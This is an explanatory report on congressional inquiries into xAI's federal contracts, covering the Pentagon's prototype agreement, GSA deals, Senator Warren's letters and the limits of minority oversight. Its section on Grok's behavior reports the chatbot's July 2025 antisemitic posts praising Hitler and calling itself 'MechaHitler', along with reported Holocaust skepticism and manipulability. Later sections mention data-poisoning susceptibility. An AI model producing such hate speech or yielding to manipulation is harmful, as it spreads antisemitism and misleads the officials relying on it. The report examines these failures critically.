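# Congressional scrutiny of xAI's federal contracts, including Senator Elizabeth Warren's inquiry

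## What has xAI sold to the US government, and what can members of Congress demand to know?

Since the summer of 2025, members of Congress, nearly all of them Democrats, have been asking how xAI came to sell artificial intelligence to the federal government. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, and its main product is Grok, a family of AI models best known as the chatbot on his social network X. On July 14, 2025, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million. About a week earlier, Grok had praised Hitler in public posts. Musk had led the administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency, until May 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon about the award in September, and other lawmakers have sent letters of their own.

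Much of the dispute depends on what kind of agreement the Pentagon signed and whether anyone has to answer a senator's letter.

### The July 2025 awards

The agreement came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) gives the purpose as speeding up the military's adoption of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won an award with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies would help build "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a chain of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time.

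The widely repeated "$200 million contract" figure is a ceiling, the most the government may spend under an agreement, not the amount committed at the start. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), its daily notice of large awards, shows that the Pentagon initially obligated (legally committed) $1,999,998 for each of the three agreements in the notice, or one percent of the ceiling.

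The name "xAI" does not appear in that notice. Its three AI entries are for Anthropic, Google's public-sector arm and a San Francisco firm called AIQ Phase LLC. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal procurement record, confirms that OpenAI's award dates from June, which is why the notice omits it. AIQ Phase is therefore the only possible match for xAI. This is an inference by elimination, but with four named winners and four agreements on near-identical terms, it is hard to see what else the entry could be.

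Later records do not show the money growing much. In HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015*, the entry for AIQ Phase, the total was still $2.0 million in mid-August 2025. OpenAI's total was the same at the end of March 2026. The AIQ Phase entry predates any use of Grok on the Pentagon's own networks, so it shows only a starting sum. Even so, $2 million is very little to Musk, whose companies have won more than $38 billion in federal contracts (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). If the award was a favor, its value lay in establishing xAI as a military supplier.

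The agreement probably has some time left. The Pentagon estimated in its notice that the work would finish in July 2026, but HigherGov lists an end date of July 14, 2027, and Anthropic described its own parallel award as a two-year agreement.

### An agreement outside the ordinary competition rules

All four awards are prototype "other transaction" agreements, a legal form Congress created so that the Pentagon could buy research and prototypes without most of the rules that govern ordinary purchases. Contract papers that a news outlet later obtained through a lawsuit confirm that the companies agreed to build prototypes, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

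The Competition in Contracting Act normally requires an agency making an ordinary purchase to hold an open competition or cite a legal exception. In the July 14 notice, the Air Force reported four offers for a maintenance contract at Tinker Air Force Base, and the Defense Logistics Agency cited the section of law that allowed it to buy support for a laser detection system from a single supplier. The three AI entries list no count of offers and no exception because the act does not apply to them.

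For these agreements, the Pentagon has a looser duty to use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent possible", according to the *Defense Primer* (2024) from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Officials need not publish a formal request for proposals and can choose a contractor based on short white papers or oral presentations. But they must meet one of several conditions, according to the *Contracting Cone*, Pentagon guidance from the Defense Acquisition University. The usual condition is that a "non-traditional" contractor, roughly a company outside the established defense industry, does a significant share of the work. The Pentagon recorded AIQ Phase under that condition.

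The Pentagon logged the AIQ Phase agreement as "competed", following a program solicitation. But the entry lists the number of bidders as "not applicable" and has no link to a solicitation. The "competed" label is weak evidence that the CDAO held a competition rather than simply handing xAI the award, because it doesn't show who else applied or how the CDAO compared them.

The legal form also affects the congressional inquiry in other ways. A losing bidder for an ordinary contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, and such protests are one of the usual ways the reasons for an award become public. The GAO generally has no jurisdiction over protests against other transactions, according to CRS, and the courts' role is limited and unsettled. For a prototype project above $500 million, Pentagon leaders must state in writing that the work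 is essential to national security and inform Congress. The four awards, at $200 million each, were well below that threshold.

If the Pentagon awarded a prototype agreement competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can give the same company a follow-on production deal without a second competition, according to a Department of Defense (2024) training presentation. The selection in the summer of 2025 may therefore be the only competition xAI has to win for this work. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) also warns that the flexibility that attracts new suppliers can weaken oversight of their costs.

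Companies and officials who sign other transaction agreements are still subject to procurement ethics rules, according to CRS. The type of agreement is therefore not a valid reason to dismiss questions about Musk's conflicts of interest.

### The civilian route

xAI's second way into government runs through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. On the day of the Pentagon award, xAI announced "Grok for Government", its versions of Grok for public agencies, and said that GSA had added its products to the government-wide purchasing list. In the company's words, which Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* reported, this let "every federal government department, agency, or office" buy from it. A place on the list is permission to sell. It brings in no money until an agency places an order.

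GSA had wanted to go further. The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract* summarizes an investigation by the magazine WIRED, based on emails and staff interviews. GSA leaders met the xAI team for two hours in early June 2025 and left enthusiastic. One employee recalled that when staff asked the leaders whether they were sure, they replied, "we gotta have Grok". The leaders were still asking about progress the week after Grok's Hitler posts, and the employee remembered staff answering, "Do you not read a newspaper?" In early August GSA announced partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the software company Box, but not xAI. Two employees told WIRED they believed the posts were the reason, but GSA has not confirmed this.

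If the staff were right, two parts of the government reacted to the same episode in opposite ways within weeks, which makes it harder to argue that officials had no reason to pause. But the evidence is a secondhand account of what unnamed staff believed, and it concerns only GSA, so it cannot show what the CDAO knew or considered.

GSA's reluctance had ended by September 2025, when it announced a deal with xAI under OneGov, its program for negotiating one price for the whole government. Each agency could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 18 months for $0.42, an offer valid until March 2027, and xAI would supply engineers to help agencies set the models up. Such low prices were normal by then; GSA (2025) had announced a $1 price for OpenAI's ChatGPT in August. xAI presumably hopes to make money from the "upgrade path" that GSA described, which leads from the cheap offer to paid subscriptions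 with security approvals, including those the Pentagon uses, and higher usage limits.

### From agreement to deployment

Grok took more than a year to get from the July 2025 award to the Pentagon's main AI website.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces that Grok will come onto Pentagon networks |
| Early February 2026 | Musk announces that SpaceX, his rocket company, is taking over xAI |
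| February 2026 | xAI reportedly agrees to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified networks |
| May 1, 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies on AI for classified networks |
| August 31, 2026 | Grok and ChatGPT join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal website for commercial AI models |

By mid-February 2026 xAI was a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Both companies were then competing in a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The takeover meant that the company lawmakers were asking about, a newcomer to defense work in July 2025, now belonged to one of the Pentagon's established contractors. By August 2026 officials were describing Grok as a product of "Starshield AI", after SpaceX's name for its government business.

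The Pentagon's decision to allow Grok on classified networks, the systems for secret information that it grades Impact Level 6 and 7, revived questions about the original award, as The Deep Dive noted in *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon also reached similar agreements with Google and OpenAI after Anthropic refused to sign one without bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons.

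The agreement to use Grok on classified systems came about six months before Grok reached GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's everyday AI portal. In a December 2025 press release quoted by The Blaze, the Pentagon had set a target of early 2026 for adding Grok to the portal, but it missed that target by months. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that GenAI.mil serves a potential 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, and that Grok is cleared there for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The dates of the agreements alone do not show whether Grok was working on military systems in between, or how much anyone was using it.

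### What a letter can compel

Democrats were in the minority in both chambers when Warren and her colleagues wrote, so they had no legal power to demand answers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), only committees and their chairs can open official investigations or issue subpoenas. Other members, including a committee's ranking member (its most senior member from the minority party), can only ask agencies and companies to cooperate voluntarily.

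The executive branch takes the same view. A 2017 Department of Justice opinion, *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight*, concluded that agencies may answer such requests "at [their] discretion". It quoted an earlier CRS manual to the effect that these members may ask for records "like any person". The Justice Department is hardly neutral, since it advises the agencies that receive the letters, but Congress's own researchers agree with it on subpoenas.

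Any person can also sue for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how The Intercept got more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's AI contract papers. A letter from a member of Congress is still useful because it puts questions on the public record and attracts reporters. An agency that ignores the letter may also have to explain why when it next needs votes for its budget.

A chair's subpoena is an order, and it can go to a private company as well as to an agency. A committee could therefore demand documents directly from SpaceX, provided the subject falls within its jurisdiction and the demand serves a legislative purpose. Congress can ask a court to enforce the subpoena or seek a criminal prosecution for contempt. Prosecution is a weaker threat against officials, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The president can also claim executive privilege over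 confidential deliberations, though a strong enough need for the information can overcome the claim. The privilege seems unlikely to cover a routine CDAO file on how the office scored four AI companies.

The majority also chooses the subject and date of hearings. The minority has a limited right to call its own witnesses, and in the House every committee member gets up to five minutes to question each witness. A Democrat could therefore have asked Hegseth the xAI question in person at any hearing he attended and perhaps gotten a refusal on camera, but five minutes of questioning seldom produces a document.

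The Pentagon's inspector general and the GAO can also examine the files without a subpoena from Congress. The inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the Department, has access to its records and can subpoena contractors' documents. A member may ask for a review, but the inspector general decides whether to open one. CRS cites findings from earlier reviews of this kind of agreement that contracting staff sometimes broke the rules when they awarded other transactions through industry groups. The GAO also has a legal right to agency records, and it accepts requests from ranking members as well as chairs. A GAO audit may therefore be the best option for a minority, though it is slow and its recommendations do not bind the agency.

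### Who holds these powers from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026. CBS News reported the projections that night in *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) and *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). By the next morning, the party had at least 54 Senate seats and was heading for about 255 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). Republicans will continue to chair the committees until the new Congress meets in January.

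House Oversight Committee Democrats identify Representative Robert Garcia as the committee's next chair in *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Statement After Democrats Secure Majority* (2026). Representative Adam Smith is seeking to return as chair of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon. In his bid, he called for closer scrutiny of military operations abroad, according to Sampson's *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* (2026). It is unclear whether either man would issue a subpoena over xAI.

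Subpoenas are easier to issue in the House. Nearly all House committees let the chair issue one alone, according to CRS, while most Senate committees require the ranking member's consent. Without that consent, a Senate chair can put the subpoena to a committee vote. Warren will sit in the majority, so a subpoena for the xAI file would need either the Republican ranking member's consent or enough Democratic votes on the committee.

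## What did Warren's September 2025 letter argue, and how well do its grounds hold up?

Warren wrote to Hegseth about the Pentagon's AI suppliers on May 28, 2025, nearly seven weeks before xAI had an award. She asked about competition and the protection of government data. That letter gives a standard for judging her September letter.

### The May letter on competition

The May letter grew out of the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, which Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, had reintroduced two weeks earlier. According to *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the bill would require the Pentagon to award contracts competitively when it buys from AI and cloud companies that it pays at least $50 million a year. The government would keep exclusive rights to its own data, and the Pentagon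 would have to lower barriers for small businesses and newcomers to defense work.

Warren's main concern was "vendor lock-in", where a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that it cannot practically switch to another. In April the White House had told federal agencies to avoid this, but it exempted national security systems. Warren asked Hegseth to explain by June 11 how he would prevent lock-in despite the exemption, as her office reported in *Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting, Pushes for Competition* (2025). She also asked how the Pentagon would make sure that suppliers kept agency data only when a contract required it, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology.

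In *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting*, Taylor and Ulmer reported for Reuters that the letter did not mention Grok or any rival model. But the letter came a week after Reuters reported that Musk's DOGE team was expanding its use of Grok to analyze government data, possibly in breach of conflict-of-interest law.

The July awards look better by the standards of Warren's May letter than she later suggested. The Pentagon gave awards to four AI companies instead of one, and one of the four was new to defense. Her bill would probably not have forced a competition for xAI's award, because the company's recorded Pentagon funding, about $2 million, was far below the bill's $50 million threshold.

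### What Warren asked in September

On September 10, 2025, Warren wrote to Hegseth again, this time about xAI alone. Her press secretary said she had sent nothing about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*. In the letter, Warren acknowledged the other awards but called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling".

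According to Field's report for The Verge, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, Warren argued that Musk might be profiting from Pentagon data he could access while running DOGE, that xAI's rights to sensitive government data might harm competition, and that Grok was prone to errors and misinformation.

Warren put dozens of questions to Hegseth and asked for answers by September 24. Her office listed five main ones in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025):

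- Did officials ever discuss the contract with Musk while he was a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep outside business interests?
- Did the contract go through a "DOGE review"?
- What work will xAI do?
- How does the Pentagon plan to bring Grok into its operations?
- Who is accountable if Grok causes an operational or security failure?

She also asked how xAI's contract differed from the other three. Most of her questions are reasonable, even to someone who doubts her case. Hegseth could have answered the ones about Musk and DOGE with a yes or no and a few dates.

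### A late addition with a short track record

Warren cited press reports that described xAI as a "late-in-the-game addition" and said the Pentagon had not considered the company before March 2025. Her office quoted a former contracting official who recalled that the contract "came out of nowhere". It also cited "analysts" who held that xAI lacked the usual reputation or track record.

The two remarks provide less evidence than they seem to, because the Deep Dive attributes both to the same former official, who spoke to NBC News. In a later letter, Warren (2026) cited NBC's July 2025 report for the line about xAI's track record.

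The better evidence in NBC's report came from a named witness, Glenn Parham, a former AI technical lead at the CDAO. He said that the office had held no talks with X or xAI by the time he left in March 2025. Parham was in a good position to know that, but he left too early to know who brought xAI in, or why. xAI's award came about four months after he left, which leaves time for an ordinary evaluation. OpenAI had received the program's first award less than a month before xAI's, on June 17, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

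The complaint about xAI's track record is weaker. Congress created other transaction agreements partly to attract companies that do not usually sell to the military, and Warren's own bill would help such companies. A short record of government work is a poor reason to exclude one. xAI's short record would matter more if the CDAO had tested the other companies' models for months and then accepted Grok on easier terms. Warren had no evidence of that, though the public record does not rule it out.

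### Grok's behavior

Warren's evidence about Grok itself was much stronger. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that Grok had been "significantly improved", according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). The antisemitic posts followed an update on July 7.

In one exchange, an account under the name Cindy Steinberg appeared to celebrate deaths in the Texas floods. The Forward reported that Grok replied that the best historical leader to deal with "such vile anti-white hate" was "Adolf Hitler, no question". When a user asked what "pattern" Hitler would have spotted, Grok pointed to Ashkenazi Jews. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in a video game. The Standard's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musks xAI competitors* reported that xAI apologized.

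Musk and his company gave different explanations. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. xAI called the posts "inappropriate" and blamed training on social media posts, The Forward reported. Field pointed to a change in Grok's system prompt as another likely cause. A system prompt is the set of instructions a company gives a chatbot before any user interacts with it. A few days before the posts, xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". It toned down the instructions afterwards.

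The cause matters because the Pentagon was buying Grok for Government, not the public Grok account on X. If the system prompt caused the problem, xAI could give government users a different one. A fault from training would be harder to remove because it could persist in any version built on the same model. Musk's explanation should worry the Pentagon more than the other two, since foreign adversaries have strong reasons to manipulate a military system.

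A government version of Grok may well behave differently from the public one, but Warren had good reason to ask for proof. Alice Qian Zhang, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Field that a company cannot "just adjust the system prompt for everything that happens". xAI had launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which leading AI companies usually publish with a major model.

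Later evidence supports Warren on this point. In her March 2026 letter, she quoted a Wall Street Journal report that tests in government settings had found Grok more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which bad data corrupts a system's results. The Journal's sources were unnamed, but they described the government's use of Grok rather than its behavior on X.

The rest of her evidence on Grok varies in quality. Warren's office cited Holocaust denial. Grok had expressed skepticism that six million Jews were killed, according to a later letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026). This is a serious failure, separate from the Hitler posts. The claim that Grok "will happily give you advice on how to commit murders and terrorist attacks" comes from a February 2025 Vox article, according to the footnotes to Warren's March 2026 letter. By September the article was more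 than six months old, and xAI had released a new flagship model. The quotation doesn't show how that model, or a government version of it, would respond.

Warren also pointed to wrong names and dates in Grok's answers about historical events and natural disasters. Her office conceded that such errors are "a common pitfall of all generative AI". It argued that Grok was different because Musk had asked X users for training material that was "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", a phrase MeriTalk quoted from the letter. Crowdsourcing facts this way is a bad idea, but Warren did not show that it made Grok less accurate than its rivals.

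None of this proves that Grok is unfit for every military task. A model can be useful for summarizing maintenance records even if its public version has produced offensive posts on social media. The Pentagon should have been most concerned by how suddenly Grok changed. A single update made a commercial product produce Nazi propaganda, and a military customer needs to know that software it tested last month will behave the same way today. Field noted that the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan warned that problems with predictability could have high stakes in defense.

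In the week between the July 7 update and the award announcement, the Pentagon could have paused to retest Grok, or at least asked xAI what had gone wrong. Soon after the awards, DefenseScoop reported, experts questioned the Pentagon's capacity for such checks because it had recently cut back its operational test and evaluation office, which examines whether systems work and are safe in realistic conditions.

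### Musk's government post and conflict-of-interest law

Warren also argued that Musk might have received "inappropriate or undue consideration" for the award. As head of DOGE, he had access to sensitive data on contracts, national security and personnel. Her office had already made a broader version of this argument in a report on Musk's 130 days in government, which suggested that agencies had turned to his companies "perhaps influenced by Musk or seeking his favor".

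Those are two different accusations. Musk may have committed a crime if he used his office to influence the award. But if officials favored xAI to please him, the award could be improper even if he did nothing illegal.

The main criminal law here is section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, which covers special government employees as well as ordinary officials. House Oversight Democrats (2025) had already accused Musk in April of violating it at the Pentagon. In a letter about another Pentagon program, reported by Common Dreams, Democratic lawmakers said a violation can bring up to five years in prison. They also cited a federal ethics rule against using public office for private gain.

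Section 208 does not stop an official from owning a company that sells to the government. It bars officials from taking a personal and substantial part, in their government role, in a specific matter when they know that they have a financial interest in it. A contract is a specific matter, while broad advice on AI policy usually is not. To show that Musk broke this law over the xAI award, an investigator would need evidence that:

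- he acted while he was still a government employee;
- his action concerned this award or the selection of companies for it;
- he acted as an official, for instance by recommending xAI or advising on the choice, and not only as the owner of a company seeking business;
- no valid waiver or exemption covered him.

Proving that Musk knew about his own stake in xAI would be the easy part.

Musk left government in May 2025. If Parham is right that nobody was talking to xAI before March, any breach involving this award probably took place between March and the end of May.

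In one known meeting during those months, Hegseth received Musk and xAI staff at the Pentagon on May 21, officials told Reuters. Taylor and Ulmer described it as Musk's second known visit there. The meeting shows that Musk, while holding a government post, could bring xAI staff to see the defense secretary less than eight weeks before the company won an award, and few competitors had an owner in that kind of position.

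Musk's meeting with Hegseth does not show that anyone discussed the award. Reuters did not report an agenda, and a defense secretary has legitimate reasons to meet AI companies. No public evidence shows that Hegseth passed anything from the meeting to the CDAO. Even if Musk asked for business that day, he may have done so as xAI's owner, which section 208 might not cover, although other ethics rules limit when government employees may represent a company before the government. An attendance list, the notes of the meeting and the CDAO's selection file would help settle the matter, so Warren had good reason to ask whether officials discussed the contract with Musk.

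Favoritism without any action by Musk would be harder to prove, but there is some evidence of attitudes that could lead to it. In the letter that Common Dreams reported, lawmakers quoted a Reuters source on Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system. The source described an attitude that defense officials had to be "sensitive and deferential to Elon Musk" because of his government role. The source was discussing another program, so the quote makes the suspicion more plausible but doesn't show what happened at the CDAO.

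The evidence that Musk used government data to help xAI is even weaker. The Washington Post's *DOGE Has the Keys to Sensitive Data That Could Help Elon Musk* found that DOGE aides could review internal assessments of thousands of NASA contracts and had near-blanket access to records at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. This information could give Musk's companies an advantage "if improperly shared." That is a real danger, but nobody has shown that xAI received Pentagon data this way or used it to win the award.

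All four companies got the same $200 million ceiling, which is decent evidence that the CDAO did not give xAI an unusually generous deal. The equal ceilings don't help much in judging whether xAI deserved to be one of the four, and favoritism would have mattered most in that choice.

Musk's public break with Trump is a better defense. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI* noted that the Pentagon announced the award after the two men had feuded for weeks. The White House had far less reason to reward Musk in July than in May. But the feud came after the May 21 meeting, and officials may have chosen xAI while Musk was still in favor and then let the process continue. How much weight the feud deserves depends on when the CDAO chose xAI.

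### Data and dependence on one supplier

Warren's remaining argument was about what xAI could do once it had the contract. She saw no sign that the agreement limited Musk's ability to collect and use data on national security or on his competitors. DefenseScoop reported that she feared xAI could use servicemembers' personal data to train its models, and that the Pentagon might later find it hard to switch suppliers.

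Warren wrote before the contract terms were public, so the lack of any visible limit proved little. The Intercept later obtained contract documents that partly support her. They allow xAI to receive test datasets built for military uses, briefings on "operational missions and threats", and Pentagon plans for adopting AI. This information is valuable to any company seeking more defense work, and Musk's SpaceX also competes for Pentagon contracts.

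But the same information-sharing clause appears in all four agreements. If it is too loose, Warren should have objected to the awards to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as well. Google also has other products to sell to the Pentagon, so Musk is not the only supplier who could use the information elsewhere. The clause does not mention servicemembers' personal records, and the government's heavy redactions to the papers may hide limits on data use.

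The argument about lock-in is the weakest in the letter. With xAI, the Pentagon had four suppliers of advanced AI instead of three, the kind of competition Warren had asked for in May. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported at the time that the awards addressed concerns about competition. The CDAO was also giving military commands access to many other generative AI models through an Army platform. Officials similarly argued in 2026 that using several companies prevents "vendor lock". By then Warren (2026) was asking about every company with a classified AI agreement, not just Musk's.

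Dependence could still develop within a single project, since a successful prototype can lead straight to production work. By then, military staff would have built their routines around Grok, and replacing it could be slow and expensive even with three rivals available. The military runs the same risk with all four companies.

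## What other questions did lawmakers put in 2025 and 2026?

Members of Congress first wrote to Musk about Grok's Hitler posts three days before the Pentagon announced xAI's award. By the fall of 2026, lawmakers had also written to the Pentagon, GSA, other AI companies and the president. The table lists the main letters and speeches, except Warren's two letters from 2025.

| Date | From | To | Main question | Reply due |
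|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 11, 2025 | 20 House members, one of them Republican | Musk | What did xAI change in Grok before the posts? | As soon as practicable |
| July 15, 2025 | Chuck Schumer, Senate Democratic leader (speech) | The Trump administration | How did xAI get the award, and on what terms? | None |
| July 18, 2025 | Laura Friedman and nine other House Democrats | Hegseth | Can Musk alter or read the government's Grok? | None |
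| July 22, 2025 | 16 members of both chambers, two of them Republican | Musk | How does xAI test for hate speech before release? | August 11 |
| July 25, 2025 | Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch | GSA | Is GSA skipping privacy and security checks? | Not reported |
| February 9, 2026 | Jon Ossoff and five other Democratic senators | Hegseth | Who will see servicemembers' data and Grok's logs? | March 2 |
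| March 15, 2026 | Warren | Hegseth | Why let Grok into classified systems despite reported warnings? | March 30 |
| March 25, 2026 | Mark Warner and five other Democratic senators | Musk and other AI executives | What limits does the company place on military use? | April 3 |
| July 6, 2026 | Warren | Hegseth | What do the eight classified AI agreements allow? | July 20 |
| October 28, 2026 | Jamie Raskin and Garcia | Trump | Has the president sought advice from Grok? | Briefing by November 11 |

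### Who chose Grok, and who controls it

Schumer raised the award on the Senate floor the day after the Pentagon announced it. He called the contract "dangerous", according to the *Congressional Record* (2025), and demanded that the administration explain how it had happened and what the terms were. In the same speech, he called on the GAO to investigate failures at the federal disaster agency, but he did not ask it to investigate xAI's award, although auditors would have had a much better chance of seeing the selection file.

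Three days later, Friedman, a California Democrat, and nine other Jewish House members asked whether the Pentagon had independently verified that Musk could not change Grok for Government's answers or view "sensitive or classified content" once the military was using it (Friedman and colleagues, 2025). They also asked who had to approve changes to the model and whether anyone had audited it since the Hitler posts.

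An owner who can change Grok's answers could slant what officers read without their noticing, and one who can see the prompts could learn what the military is planning. The Pentagon can reduce the first risk by using a fixed, tested version of Grok and approving every update, and the second by running Grok on computers that xAI cannot access. Neither safeguard depends on what anyone thinks of Musk, so these questions were more useful than the letter's complaint about his "extremist predilections". Friedman also asked the Pentagon to confirm that extremist outputs would "never reappear", but nobody could honestly promise that about a language model.

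Lawmakers had some evidence that xAI could change Grok quickly. Their July 11 letter, published in the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), quoted Grok's statement that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened its filters. This is poor evidence, because a chatbot can make up a plausible account of its own training. xAI's edit to the system prompt a few days before the posts is much better evidence, though it concerned the public version of Grok.

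Garcia and Lynch, the current and former ranking members of the House Oversight Committee, questioned GSA after the news site FedScoop found signs that the agency's programmers were building Grok into their AI tools. The two men feared that agencies could adopt Grok "without following legally mandated procedures that protect privacy and cybersecurity", according to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok's use in government*. They asked for GSA's communications with xAI and the Pentagon, and for the names and financial disclosures of everyone at GSA who was evaluating xAI's models. The disclosures could have shown whether any evaluator had a stake in Musk's companies.

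Their security complaint was less solid. It relied partly on FedRAMP, the government's security review program for cloud services, which FedScoop noted AI tools do not always have to go through. GSA also tested Grok before signing its own deal with xAI in September. An unnamed GSA official said the agency's AI safety team had tried to reproduce the July problems in Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. GSA then cleared Grok 4 for use within the team's guidelines.

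### Did any Republican question the contract?

Three Republicans joined the complaints about Grok itself. Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska helped lead the July 11 letter, in which House members asked Musk whether xAI had trained Grok on Nazi material. Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma and Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey signed the July 22 letter, in which lawmakers called xAI's failure to prevent hate speech "reckless", according to Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language*.

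Bacon's letter came too early to mention the award. Lankford and Smith wrote eight days after the Pentagon announced it, but it was Axios that connected their letter to the contract. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), the lawmakers worried that Grok would spread antisemitism across "platforms like X and Tesla", and they asked how xAI tested its models before release.

No Republican signed any of the letters to the Pentagon or GSA in the table, but this doesn't prove that Republicans were happy with the award. Friedman's letter, for instance, also accused the Pentagon of tolerating antisemitism in its own ranks, and few Republicans would have wanted to sign that. But Lankford and Smith had publicly doubted xAI's testing, and their doubts are at least as relevant to the military as to X users.

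### Servicemembers' data and SpaceX

In 2026, lawmakers asked less about how xAI had won its award and more about what Grok would have access to, how secure it was and what the military would do with it. Friedman had already raised some of these questions, but in July 2025 the Pentagon had not yet announced any plan to put Grok on its networks.

It announced one in December. In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth said that Grok would join GenAI.mil later that month. He also ordered the military services to list their data, including intelligence data, within 30 days so that AI systems could use it. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

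In response to the speech, Ossoff and five other senators (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect servicemembers' data, whether it had compared Grok with other AI systems and whether it had reviewed Grok's earlier failures before the announcement. Because SpaceX was taking over xAI, they also asked whether SpaceX could gain access to the Pentagon's prompts, Grok's answers and the logs of both.

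Those records can be as sensitive as the documents they draw on. If an official asked Grok to compare bids for a satellite launch, for example, the prompt might contain the prices that SpaceX's rivals had offered. The senators had no evidence that SpaceX would receive such logs, but it was sensible to ask before Grok went into wide use, because a clear contract term and technical controls could prevent the problem.

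### Warren's letter on classified access

On February 23, 2026, a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). When Warren wrote to Hegseth three weeks later, she had reports that government specialists had warned about Grok. Her September letter had relied on Musk's government role and Grok's public behavior.

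She had no published agency findings to support her claims. The most serious ones came from a February 27 Wall Street Journal article, which attributed them to unnamed people. Other accounts of the warnings, including those by the campaign group Public Citizen and the news site Futurism, drew on the same article, so they don't independently confirm it.

The most damaging claim, which Warren quoted from the Journal, was that the National Security Agency (NSA) "conducted a classified review" and found "particular security concerns" with Grok that other models didn't have. The NSA, which collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks, is well qualified to make that judgment. The comparison with other models matters because every chatbot has some weaknesses. But because the review is secret, outsiders can't tell what the concerns were, how serious they were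 or whether xAI has fixed them.

GSA officials also warned that Grok was overly compliant and susceptible to manipulation, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. That could still be consistent with GSA's decision to clear Grok 4 in September, because GSA cleared the model only within certain guidelines, and a chatbot that is good enough for drafting routine emails may be too easy to manipulate for secret work. The reported warning also matches Musk's explanation of the Hitler posts, that Grok had been "too compliant".

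Warren also repeated the Journal's report that Grok was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false material in the data a model learns from or consults. The resulting wrong answers may be limited to one subject, so ordinary tests can miss them. According to xAI, Grok had learned from social media posts, which anyone can write, including a foreign intelligence service. Moving Grok to a closed network would not remove anything harmful it had already learned. Warren gave no figures, so it is unclear how much more susceptible Grok was than other models.

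According to the Journal, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI also circulated memos warning about Grok's safety and later resigned, partly because he believed that safety and governance "had become an afterthought". His view deserves weight because of his job. The chief's division issued the Pentagon's policy on generative AI and led its "red teaming" of the most advanced models, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, a biography of one holder of the post.

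Warren's press release emphasized the resignation more than her letter did. In *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), her office said the chief had left after his memos received "little to no attention". The passage Warren quoted in the letter describes a broader complaint about the Pentagon's rush to expand AI, so Grok may have been only one of his reasons for leaving.

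Warren also used two examples from the public version of Grok. One was the BBC's August 2025 report that hundreds of thousands of private conversations with Grok were appearing in Google results. Google cannot search a classified network, so the same leak could not happen there, but the episode is evidence of how carefully xAI handles data in general.

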